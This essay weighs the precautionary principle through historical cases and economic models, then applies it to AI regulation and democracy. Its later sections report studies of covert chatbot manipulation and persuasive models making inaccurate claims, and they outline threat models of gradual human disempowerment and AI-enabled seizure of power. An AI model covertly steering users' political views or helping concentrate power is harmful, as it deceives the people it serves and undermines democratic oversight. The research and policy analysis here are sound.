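The American government required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that it doesn't have this effect in people. Two other false alarms led to a long reluctance to approve irradiated food and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned in force.

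The fourth false alarm did the most harm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at an American base fell ill with a new strain of swine flu that resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths.

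One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and stockpiling it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. This would have kept mass vaccination possible without exposing anyone to side effects. The head of the government's disease control agency reportedly thought distributing the vaccine would then take too long. He had some reason to worry, because in 1957 a flu epidemic arrived when doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses. But the advisory committee apparently never discussed stockpiling in its formal meeting.

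Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their chapter is based on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which Cox criticises in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). Cox thinks testing the precautionary principle against past cases is an excellent idea, but he objects that the study's criteria could label even a nonexistent risk "real". For example, he says the study treats regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. The study's list of real risks also includes monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that food regulators generally consider safe.

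Hansen also co-edited the 2013 volume, according to the European Environment Agency. In it, the agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes opposition to the precautionary principle to vested interests and to scientists who won't acknowledge ignorance. The verdicts may still be right, and Hansen and Tickner admit that the classification is partly subjective and publish the full list so others can check it. But a critic of precaution would probably have sorted the cases differently.

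Four of the 88 cases, or about 5%, proved harmless, but the share would rise to 41% if all 32 undecided cases did too. Neither figure measures how often precaution is mistaken in general, because the list contains only cases that somebody had already complained about.

Even an accurate false-alarm rate would be hard to interpret. In the running example, officials who can wait and learn should delay a project that has a 30% probability of harm. If they delay 100 such projects, about 70 will turn out to be harmless, although all 100 decisions were right. Good precautions against irreversible harm can therefore produce many false alarms. If only 5% of precautions proved unnecessary, that might mean governments were waiting for too much evidence before acting.

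### The Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans, and related chemicals called halons. They feared that these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation.

Some accounts say that the treaty was a response to proof, and others that it rested on theory alone. The evidence at the time was between the two:

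- **The mechanism was a well-developed theory.** In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them down and releases chlorine. Other scientists had already suggested that chlorine could destroy ozone there.
- **Scientists had observed the ozone hole.** In 1985 a British team reported that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s.
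- **They had not established its cause.** The hole didn't fit the existing models, and natural causes were still possible. An expedition in 1986 had found unusual chlorine chemistry over Antarctica, but this did not settle the question.
- **They had not confirmed a loss elsewhere.** Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically meaningful decline over the middle latitudes, where most people live.

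Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, adds that the models predicted no global depletion for at least twenty years at existing emission levels. Benedick was the chief American negotiator, so he may be inclined to stress how bold the treaty was, but his dates show how soon the evidence arrived. About two weeks after the signing, an expedition to Antarctica reported high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs and halons were responsible, and found small but significant losses over the northern hemisphere.

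Governments would have lost little by waiting six months for this evidence if they had then signed the same treaty, but nobody could be sure that the expedition would settle the question or that a difficult agreement would still be possible. The treaty began with limits on eight chemicals, without a commitment to phase them out completely, and provided for regular expert reviews. Governments later extended it to more than 90 chemicals and sped up the cuts. If CFCs had proved harmless, governments could have relaxed the limits, although companies would not have recovered what they had spent on substitutes.

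Waiting for clear damage to the ozone layer would have been dangerous. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica roughly tripled from its natural level without any visible effect, and then ozone collapsed once chlorine passed about two parts per billion. He says satellites missed the collapse because their computers rejected such low readings as errors. Later studies indicated that the Antarctic loss would have been permanent if governments had only held chlorine at its existing level.

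The ozone layer is recovering slowly. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), cites a 2022 assessment's estimates that ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The ozone hole varies a lot from year to year. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the 2026 hole was unusually big but that recovery remains on track. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research suggesting that chemical emissions and space debris could delay recovery by up to a decade.

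### Japan's nuclear shutdown

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Japan then shut down its other reactors, which had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity, and replaced most of the lost power by burning imported fossil fuels. Electricity became more expensive, so people used less of it, including for heating.

In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated how many people died because electricity prices rose. Prices rose by as much as 38% in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power, and by less elsewhere. The researchers used this difference to measure how much more electricity use fell where prices rose more, and whether very cold weather then became deadlier there. They attributed at least 1,280 extra deaths to higher prices between 2011 and 2014 in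 Japan's 21 largest cities, which have about 28% of its population.

In a research brief, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) compared the deaths from higher prices with those from the accident itself. Nobody had directly attributed any deaths to radiation, though projections put the eventual total at 130. The evacuation had caused an estimated 1,232 deaths. The sum, 1,362, is slightly more than the estimate for the 21 cities, so higher prices killed more people than the accident only if that estimate is extended to the rest of Japan. If everyone else had faced the same risk, the national total would be about 4,600, but this is a rough guess because rural areas have older populations and many homes in the coldest regions use kerosene for heating.

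The comparison is also less damaging to precaution in general than it sounds, although about 90% of the deaths attributed to the accident came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. A government deciding whether to restart its reactors can't prevent an accident that has already happened. It should compare the deaths caused by keeping them off with the deaths expected from another accident if they run, and the study doesn't estimate the second number. The study's count of deaths from higher prices also excludes deaths from the air pollution that extra fossil fuel causes.

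The published version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), still reports that higher electricity prices increased deaths in very cold weather, but its abstract drops the claim that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident. Even this narrower finding shows that the precaution did serious harm. Japan began restarting reactors in 2015, but it couldn't reverse the deaths that had already occurred.

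Under Hansen and Tickner's method, this shutdown would probably not count as a false alarm, because nuclear accidents are a real danger. They decided that the American halt in building nuclear plants was not a false alarm partly for that reason. So a low count of false alarms doesn't show that precautions usually do more good than harm.

### The invasion of Iraq

The American government defended its 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by arguing that waiting for proof was too dangerous. In October 2002, President George W. Bush said that Iraq might be developing nuclear weapons and that "we cannot wait for the final proof", which could come as a mushroom cloud. His argument had the same form as the case for environmental precaution.

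The invasion of Iraq was itself an irreversible step, and inspections offered a way to learn more first. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said the key remaining tasks would take months, not years. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

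In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction when the war began and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. By then the war had removed the Iraqi government and killed thousands of civilians. The violence that followed raised the civilian death toll to well over 100,000.

Supporters of the invasion could reply that waiting had drawbacks too. Iraq had obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, and it probably cooperated in 2003 because a large army was on its border. The United States couldn't keep that army there indefinitely. This is a good argument for setting a deadline, but a weak one for stopping inspections after less than four months.

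The threshold with learning, *c*/D, applies to the war itself. If keeping the troops in place for several more months would have been a twentieth as bad as a needless war, the government should have postponed the invasion if the chance that it was needless was above 5%. That comparison has to include any danger from Iraq in the meantime, but the inspectors were there to detect that danger. Steel's consistency test, which holds a precaution to the same standard as the danger it is meant to prevent, also suggests that invading without waiting was a mistake.

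### What the record leaves out

When a precaution works, the harm doesn't happen, so people may conclude that there was never any danger. The 2001 report mentions the millennium bug as a possible false alarm. Companies and governments spent heavily on fixing computers that might have failed on 1 January 2000, and few serious failures followed. Critics point out that countries which prepared less also had few problems. Defenders of the spending answer that those countries benefited from software that others had already fixed. No one can check what would have happened without the repairs.

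Estimates of averted harm depend on a model of what would otherwise have happened. The American environmental health network CHE (2013) published figures suggesting that CFC controls prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. These numbers may be roughly right, but no one knows that the controls spared them personally.

Benefits that people give up are just as hard to count. A family whose child dies of food poisoning is unlikely to blame the slow approval of irradiated meat. Hansen and Tickner report an American estimate that irradiating 10% of poultry would save up to $50 million a year, but note that better hygiene might achieve much of the same benefit. They found no complete estimate of the costs and benefits. The question about costs and benefits was likewise the hardest to answer in the 2001 histories, partly because most contributors were technical experts, not economists.

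Some catastrophes can't appear in the record because they would leave nobody alive to consult it. If such a disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of surviving 50 years would still be about 61%, so half a century without one is only weak evidence that the risk is lower. Smaller accidents and near misses do leave records, and investigators can learn more from them than from the fact that people are still alive.

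## Choosing a measure: trials, speed limits, reserve powers and bans

In 1976 American officials had enough evidence of a possible flu pandemic to justify making a vaccine, but probably not enough to justify giving it to 40 million people. Asking whether weak evidence justifies "precaution" in general hides this difference. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that nobody can answer this without naming a specific measure, because the loss from intervening by mistake depends on the intervention.

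The threshold rule applies to each measure separately. G becomes the benefit the measure gives up if the activity is harmless, and L becomes the net loss it prevents if the activity is harmful. Banning the project in the running example gives up 40 and prevents a loss of 50, so a ban is better than doing nothing when the probability of harm is above 44%. Suppose a warning label would give up only 2 and prevent a loss of 10. The label is better than doing nothing when the probability is above 2/12, or 17%. At a 20% probability of harm, a government choosing between the two should require the label rather than ban the project.

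A measure with a low threshold isn't necessarily the best one. At 60%, the label is better than doing nothing by 5.2 on average, but the ban is better by 14. Kaivanto therefore recommends first finding the measures that the evidence supports, then comparing their net benefits. The comparison should include any harm the measure itself causes, such as the warming from some of the gases that replaced CFCs. Courts ask for something similar when they require precautions to be proportionate.

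### A trial at one tenth of full scale

When people can learn only by doing, they may learn things from a small trial that they couldn't learn from a complete halt. Suppose the decider runs the project at one tenth of full scale for the first period, and this reveals the truth. The yield and the harm both shrink to a tenth, but the trial's harm is still irreversible.

The trial yields 1 in the first period. If the project is harmless, the decider expands it and gains 30 more. If it is harmful, the decider doesn't expand it and the loss is 6 instead of 60. The trial is therefore worth

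1 + 30 × (1 − p) − 6 × p = 31 − 36p

Going ahead at full scale is still worth 40 − 90p, and refusing is worth 0. Full scale is best when the probability of harm is below 17%, the trial between 17% and 86%, and refusal above 86%.

| Probability of harm | Full scale now | Trial | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 | 27.4 | 0 |
| 30% | 13 | 20.2 | 0 |
| 60% | −14 | 9.4 | 0 |
| 90% | −41 | −1.4 | 0 |

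At 60%, the one-off rule led to refusal. The same evidence now supports a trial, although the trial will probably do some harm. Showing that a full launch would be reckless is therefore not enough to justify a government ban on the project. Opponents also have to show that a trial would be too dangerous or would reveal too little.

### Why containment decides whether a trial helps

The trial works well here because a tenth of the activity does a tenth of the harm. But some harms don't shrink with the activity. One downloaded copy of a dangerous file can spread as widely as a thousand, and a few escaped animals can establish an invasive species.

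If even a small trial would release the full harm, the trial is worth 1 + 30 × (1 − p) − 60 × p, or 31 − 90p. That is always 9 less than going ahead at full scale, because the trial carries the same risk and gives up most of the first period's yield. The choice is then between going ahead at full scale and not going ahead at all, and the threshold returns to 44%.

Many cases lie in between:

| Share of the full harm that the trial releases | When the trial is the best choice |
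|---|---|
| 10% | Between 17% and 86% |
| 25% | Between 20% and 69% |
| 50% | Between 30% and 52% |
| Two thirds or more | Never |

Containment can also fail by accident. If a trial normally causes a tenth of the harm but has a 10% chance of causing all of it, the trial is the best option between 19% and 75%.

For very severe harms, the decider may need a smaller trial. If the full loss is 6,000 instead of 60, a trial at one tenth of full scale does harm of 600 and is worth running only when the probability of harm is below about 5%. A trial at one thousandth of full scale does harm of 6 and is worth running when that probability is below about 83%, provided it still reveals the truth. But a trial that small could easily miss a rare side effect.

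Supporters of a trial need evidence that they can contain it, which deserves as much scrutiny as the evidence of harm. If they can't contain it, the trial is not a compromise between launching and banning. A ban may be the right choice even at a probability of harm that would otherwise justify a trial, and the most useful research during the ban is often on containment.

### Whether people learn by waiting or by using

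A trial is worth running only if waiting would teach less. In the running example, if the truth would emerge after one period anyway, going ahead at full scale is better than the trial below 17%, and waiting is better above it. Economists who model AI regulation reach different conclusions partly because they make different assumptions about how much waiting would teach.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that people learn by waiting. In its model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, which would damage the industries that use it and leave some of them unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

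An industry should switch when the yearly gain from switching exceeds the product of three numbers: the yearly chance of disaster, the chance that the industry will be unable to switch back, and the loss if it can't. This is close to Bernanke's rule for irreversible investment. Industries that would suffer the least damage should switch first, and the others should follow as disaster seems less likely.

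In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a new technology will eventually cause a disaster, after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using it would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. On these assumptions, the probability that a disaster is coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. Adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points.

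In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the possible damage grows with its capabilities, and a short delay matters less when the benefits will keep growing for a long time. This result depends on the damage being large. Acemoglu and Lensman also stress how little anyone knows about the true values of these quantities, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrations and not recommendations.

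They find that companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Companies might also start with the wrong industries. For example, a social media platform could profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. A government could improve on this by letting low-damage industries decide when to adopt the technology and barring the others from using it until a set date, which amounts to a temporary ban on some uses.

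Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people learn about harms by using AI. In his model, the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of possible uses that people have adopted. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but does damage of 3 in each if AI is harmful. Without learning, a government should allow it only if p, the probability that AI is harmful, is below 33%. If use in the first period reveals the harm and the government can then stop AI use, full adoption is worth 2 − 4p and makes sense up to 50%, so learning is a reason to adopt AI faster in this example.

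If people can't reverse adoption, the effect depends on how worried the government was to begin with. At a 30% probability of harm, a government that expected to learn nothing would allow full adoption. If it expects to learn from use, it should start with about 58%. At 35%, it would otherwise refuse, but the prospect of learning justifies starting with a little under half. Gans compares the two kinds of learning as follows, where an optimist is someone who would adopt AI without any prospect of learning:

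| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| By waiting or in a laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; no change for pessimists |

Each assumption is plausible for some harms. Laboratories can test whether a drug is toxic before anyone sells it. Gans doubts that they can predict how pupils will study once they have AI, or how a social media algorithm will change people's behaviour over several years. Acemoglu and Lensman agree that early use may help people learn, but say they left this out mainly for simplicity. A regulator should therefore ask how people would discover the particular harm it fears, because a delay that makes sense for one AI risk may only postpone the discovery of another.

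Gans also suggests that governments could make mistakes easier to correct by funding AI designs that the market neglects, so that people can switch if the dominant design proves harmful. Without such alternatives, regulators may discover the harm only when the dominant design is too far ahead to be realistically replaced.

### Trials when developers and regulators disagree

A company may consider its product safe while the regulator doesn't. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) examines which policy works best if developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and the regulator can't tell how optimistic each developer is.

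Economists find that taxes on harm generally fail here, although they often recommend them elsewhere. If the government charges for damage after it happens, an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too much. If the government charges in advance, it has to adjust the tax to the developer's beliefs, and developers can pay less by pretending to be pessimistic. Limited liability further weakens charges after the fact, because a company can't pay for damage greater than its resources.

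Guerreiro and colleagues propose a solution with two stages. When the expected harm is high enough, the regulator requires a test on a limited number of users, then uses the results to approve the product or withdraw it. The regulator sets the limits from its own estimates, so it doesn't need to know what the developer believes. Governments already let companies test financial services and self-driving cars on a limited scale under supervision, in what are called *regulatory sandboxes*. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite a company's voluntary version of such a test, Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

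This solution works only if the regulator can reverse the release. If nobody can, the best policy in the model is to allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the others. The uncontained trial in the running example leads to the same all-or-nothing choice.

Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by society's beliefs, so their result doesn't show that the regulator is right about the danger. Suppose the project's developer estimates a 10% probability of harm and the regulator estimates 30%. Requiring the contained trial wastes 3.6 on average if the developer is right, while failing to require it wastes 7.2 if the regulator is right. A mandatory trial is a reasonable response to this disagreement, but a regulator that was nearly always too pessimistic would waste a lot of time and money.

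Kaivanto explains why limiting the scale makes test results more useful. He compares the regulator to someone deciding how strong a signal from an unreliable detector must be before acting on it. At a 30% prior probability of harm, with the one-off values of 40 and 50, the regulator should stop the project if the test result is at least 1.9 times as likely to come from a harmful project as from a harmless one. If the possible net loss is 5,000, the regulator should refuse the project unless the result is more than 50 times as likely to come from a harmless project as from a harmful one. Few tests are that informative, so waiting for one makes little sense.

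Kaivanto calls the first case an amber light, meaning that the regulator should wait and monitor, and the second a red light. The light is green if the benefits are large enough compared with the possible harm. A sandbox limits the possible loss and so keeps more products in the amber range. But he doubts that sandboxes suit *foundation models*, the general-purpose AI models that companies adapt for many products, because these models are hard to contain. Nobody can list all the ways people might use or abuse them, and people can run copies on their own computers in any country.

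### A cap on how fast a technology grows

A trial followed by a decision is the simplest kind of speed limit. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a more general version in which people learn both by waiting and by using the technology. In each period, a company chooses how far to scale up the technology, and it can't scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gains more than society does if the technology is good, or loses less if it is bad.

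The regulator works out how it would scale the technology up if it were in charge and had only its own information. It then makes this plan a cap, which it updates as evidence arrives. The company may go more slowly but not faster, and it pays no tax or penalty below the cap. In the running example, if the probability of harm is 30% and evidence comes only from using the technology, the cap would be one tenth of full scale in the first period. The regulator would remove the cap after a good result and allow no further growth after a bad one.

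Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however its interests differ from society's within the limits of the model. The proof has two parts:

1. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can do better than the regulator's own plan. That plan is therefore the most that any policy can guarantee.
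2. If the company chooses to go more slowly than the cap, it must expect to gain by holding back. Since it is keener to take risks than society is, society gains from its restraint too. The outcome is then at least as good as under the regulator's plan.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the number of possible scales is finite, then of the policies with the same guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later. This matters because companies may not take a limit seriously if they expect the regulator to drop it. Slower growth can also give people time to make a technology safer, and Koh and Sanguanmoo say their results still hold when they add this to the model.

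The proof shows what kind of limit to use, but not how strict it should be. A regulator that is badly wrong about the danger will set the cap in the wrong place. The model has only one company, so it doesn't cover a race between companies or countries, and it assumes the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to monitor it. A gradual increase also gives less protection if the technology shows no sign of danger until it reaches the scale at which the disaster happens.

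In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that with hindsight this pause "seems premature", because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling them up.

That is relevant evidence about how people learn, but a harmless outcome doesn't prove that the pause would have been a mistake, as with any false alarm. Whether the pause was justified depends on how much people in 2023 could have expected to learn during it, compared with six months of further scaling. If they expected to learn mainly from building the systems, a speed limit would have been better than a complete stop.

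### Building powers now and using them later

A government that isn't ready to impose any limit can still prepare to do so. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend avoiding heavy regulation of AI for now while building the government's ability to regulate it later. They expect this preparation to take years, so governments can't leave it until the danger is obvious. Among other things, they want governments to:

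- collect information from AI companies and protect employees who report dangers
- hire experts and test advanced models
- help companies protect their models from theft
- pass flexible rules, including some that take effect only if a specified event happens.

These measures need much less evidence of danger than a ban because they give up little. In the running example, suppose a reporting rule causes a loss of 0.1 but would prevent a loss of 5 if the project is harmful. The rule is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 2%. Winter and Bullock describe an abandoned American proposal that would have required about five companies to email the government every few months.

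California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require developers of the most advanced AI to publish their policies on catastrophic risks. The European Union's Code of Practice asks for more detail, including a report on how each model complies with the company's safety framework, and companies send some of these documents to a regulator. One remaining gap is that SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks only if their job involves managing such risks.

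Opponents of regulation sometimes demand evidence of harm before accepting even disclosure rules. But companies hold much of that evidence, including internal test results and usage records. If lawmakers wait for proof of harm before requiring disclosure, they may never get it. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that lawmakers should start with rules that produce information, before rules that restrict what companies may build. A high standard of evidence can be reasonable for a ban, but applying it to disclosure prevents people from finding out whether a ban is necessary.

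The main worry about Winter and Bullock's strategy is that governments will use their powers too late. Suppose officials allow the contained trial in the running example and plan to stop the project if it proves harmful, but there is a 50% chance that they will fail to act in time. The trial is then worth 31 − 63p and is the best choice only when p is between 33% and 49%, instead of between 17% and 86%. If officials are certain to fail, the trial is worth 31 − 90p, the same as one that nobody can contain.

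Winter and Bullock take this worry seriously, but their proposals only partly answer it. They point out that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so relying on it to pass a new law in an emergency is risky. They chose not to recommend broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them, and they cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic as an example of such abuse. This is a good reason for caution, but without those powers a government may know about a danger and be unable to stop it.

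Rules that take effect only after a specified event could fill part of this gap. Legislators could debate and limit a power in advance rather than pass a law during a crisis. Some people worry that officials with new powers will look for excuses to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that powers to collect information are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise how agencies use them. That reply is weaker for powers to stop a company's work, which need narrower conditions and a quick way to appeal.

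### Checks for any measure

A measure needs a clear trigger, meaning the event or finding that brings it into force or makes it stricter. The trigger has to leave enough time to respond. If use of a product doubles every six months and the regulator needs a year to act, use will quadruple in that time, so the trigger must be no higher than a quarter of the level the regulator wants to stay below.

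Triggers can also become obsolete. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, according to Winter and Bullock, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. They recommend letting an agency update such definitions, since amending a law takes much longer.

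An expiry date reduces the danger that an unnecessary ban will stay in force, but it should come after the evidence is expected. A two-year ban is little use if the study needed to assess the harm takes five years. Legislators should also decide whether the measure continues or lapses if nobody acts, based on which mistake would be harder to correct. If the feared harm is permanent and the restriction is a small burden, the measure should continue until someone ends it, but if the restriction itself could cause deaths, it should lapse unless someone renews it.

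Governments should review these measures frequently. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends periodic review as part of the default approach to new technologies, and warns that companies may get around rules. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, treat regulation as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon. These options are valuable only if officials monitor the results and are willing to reopen earlier decisions. A review should check whether the measure is producing the information it was adopted to provide, because without proper monitoring officials take the risks of a trial and learn nothing from it.

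The last thing to check is who bears the burden of proof and how much proof they need. Kaivanto quotes a 2002 statement by Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, that governments should prevent risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Taken literally, this requires proof of zero risk, which the judges in Alpharma's case thought impossible.

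Even a lower standard can be impossible to meet if the evidence can come only from an activity that the law forbids. Developers usually know the most about their products, so it makes sense to ask them for evidence. But a regulator should say in advance what evidence would be enough and allow a contained trial to produce it. If no trial could be contained, the regulator should acknowledge that the requirement is in effect a ban and justify it to the standard of evidence required for a ban.

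## Applying the argument to AI and democratic institutions

People who warn that AI threatens democracy tend to make three claims. The first is that persuasive chatbots and fabricated content will distort elections. The second is that citizens will lose influence over institutions as governments and companies rely on AI instead of people. The third is that a small group could use AI to seize or keep power without anyone else's cooperation. Researchers have run large experiments on the first claim, but the harm it involves is the easiest to reverse. The other two involve more lasting harm, and the case for them is mostly theoretical.

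### How persuasive chatbots are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations shifted opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In a follow-up to one experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

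The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, but about 30% of the claims in the most persuasive conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Extra training made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one, so rules that cover only the biggest AI companies would miss some persuasive models.

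Opinions about candidates are harder to change. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 people talk to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports an effect of 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a third of which lasted a month. It estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), so it is unclear how far the result applies to a real campaign.

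Chatbots can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions under their own names. A conversation with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. Most of this effect came from people who already supported the cause. A campaign might therefore use chatbots to mobilise its supporters even if it can't convert many opponents, though signing a petition takes much less effort than voting.

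All these studies paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, which another group had at the end, shifted them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point after the eight weeks of covert persuasion and 21 points after the single open conversation. The 1-point shift could easily have been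 due to chance.

Four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered the argument, although the researchers had added features to steer conversations towards economics. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. People in the stealth group also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

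A determined company could do more than Velez and colleagues did, for example by training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it. But their study is the best evidence so far about covert persuasion, and it suggests that the earlier experiments measure the effect of conversations that seldom happen. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Suppose all of those chatbots had pushed the same candidate and raised that candidate's support among their users by 3 percentage points. The shift across the electorate would be 0.24 points, enough to decide only a very close race.

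### What happened in recent elections

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 election deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video) from around the world. They found that about half weren't meant to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That implies they spent about $60,000 in 2024. The true figures may be higher because AI use is hard to spot. In September, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) counted at least 164 such ads and called this an undercount.

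Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the ads, and the party did badly. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since a party can lose even if its ads helped. Measuring their effect would require showing the ads in randomly chosen areas. But the result counts against predictions that large numbers of fakes would be enough to decide elections.

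Fakes may do slower damage by making people distrust everything. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports experts' fears that voters will start doubting real material too. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to place almost 100 invented news stories in real outlets under the names of seven nonexistent reporters. Ahmed and his colleagues also found that most chatbots couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. These cases show that fakes can be published and go undetected, but not how much trust they destroy, which is harder to measure than a shift in votes.

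Ordinary chatbot mistakes could matter as much as propaganda. Bode and Groome describe tests in which chatbots were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time on most questions about when, where and how to vote, and less accurate in Spanish. Someone who goes to the wrong polling station on the last day loses that vote for good.

However, most of the harm described in the first claim is reversible. A voter who believed a fake this year can vote differently in the next election, provided it is held and the votes are counted honestly. A distorted election does permanent damage mainly when the winner uses the office to prevent a fair election later.

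### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their institutions without a coup and without any AI system disobeying its instructions. Their argument has four steps:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers.
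2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at this work, competition forces organisations to use it, including those that would rather not.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to respond to them, so votes, strikes and boycotts lose their force.
4. The losses reinforce one another. For instance, companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for rules that favour them, and a government that depends on their taxes will be reluctant to refuse.

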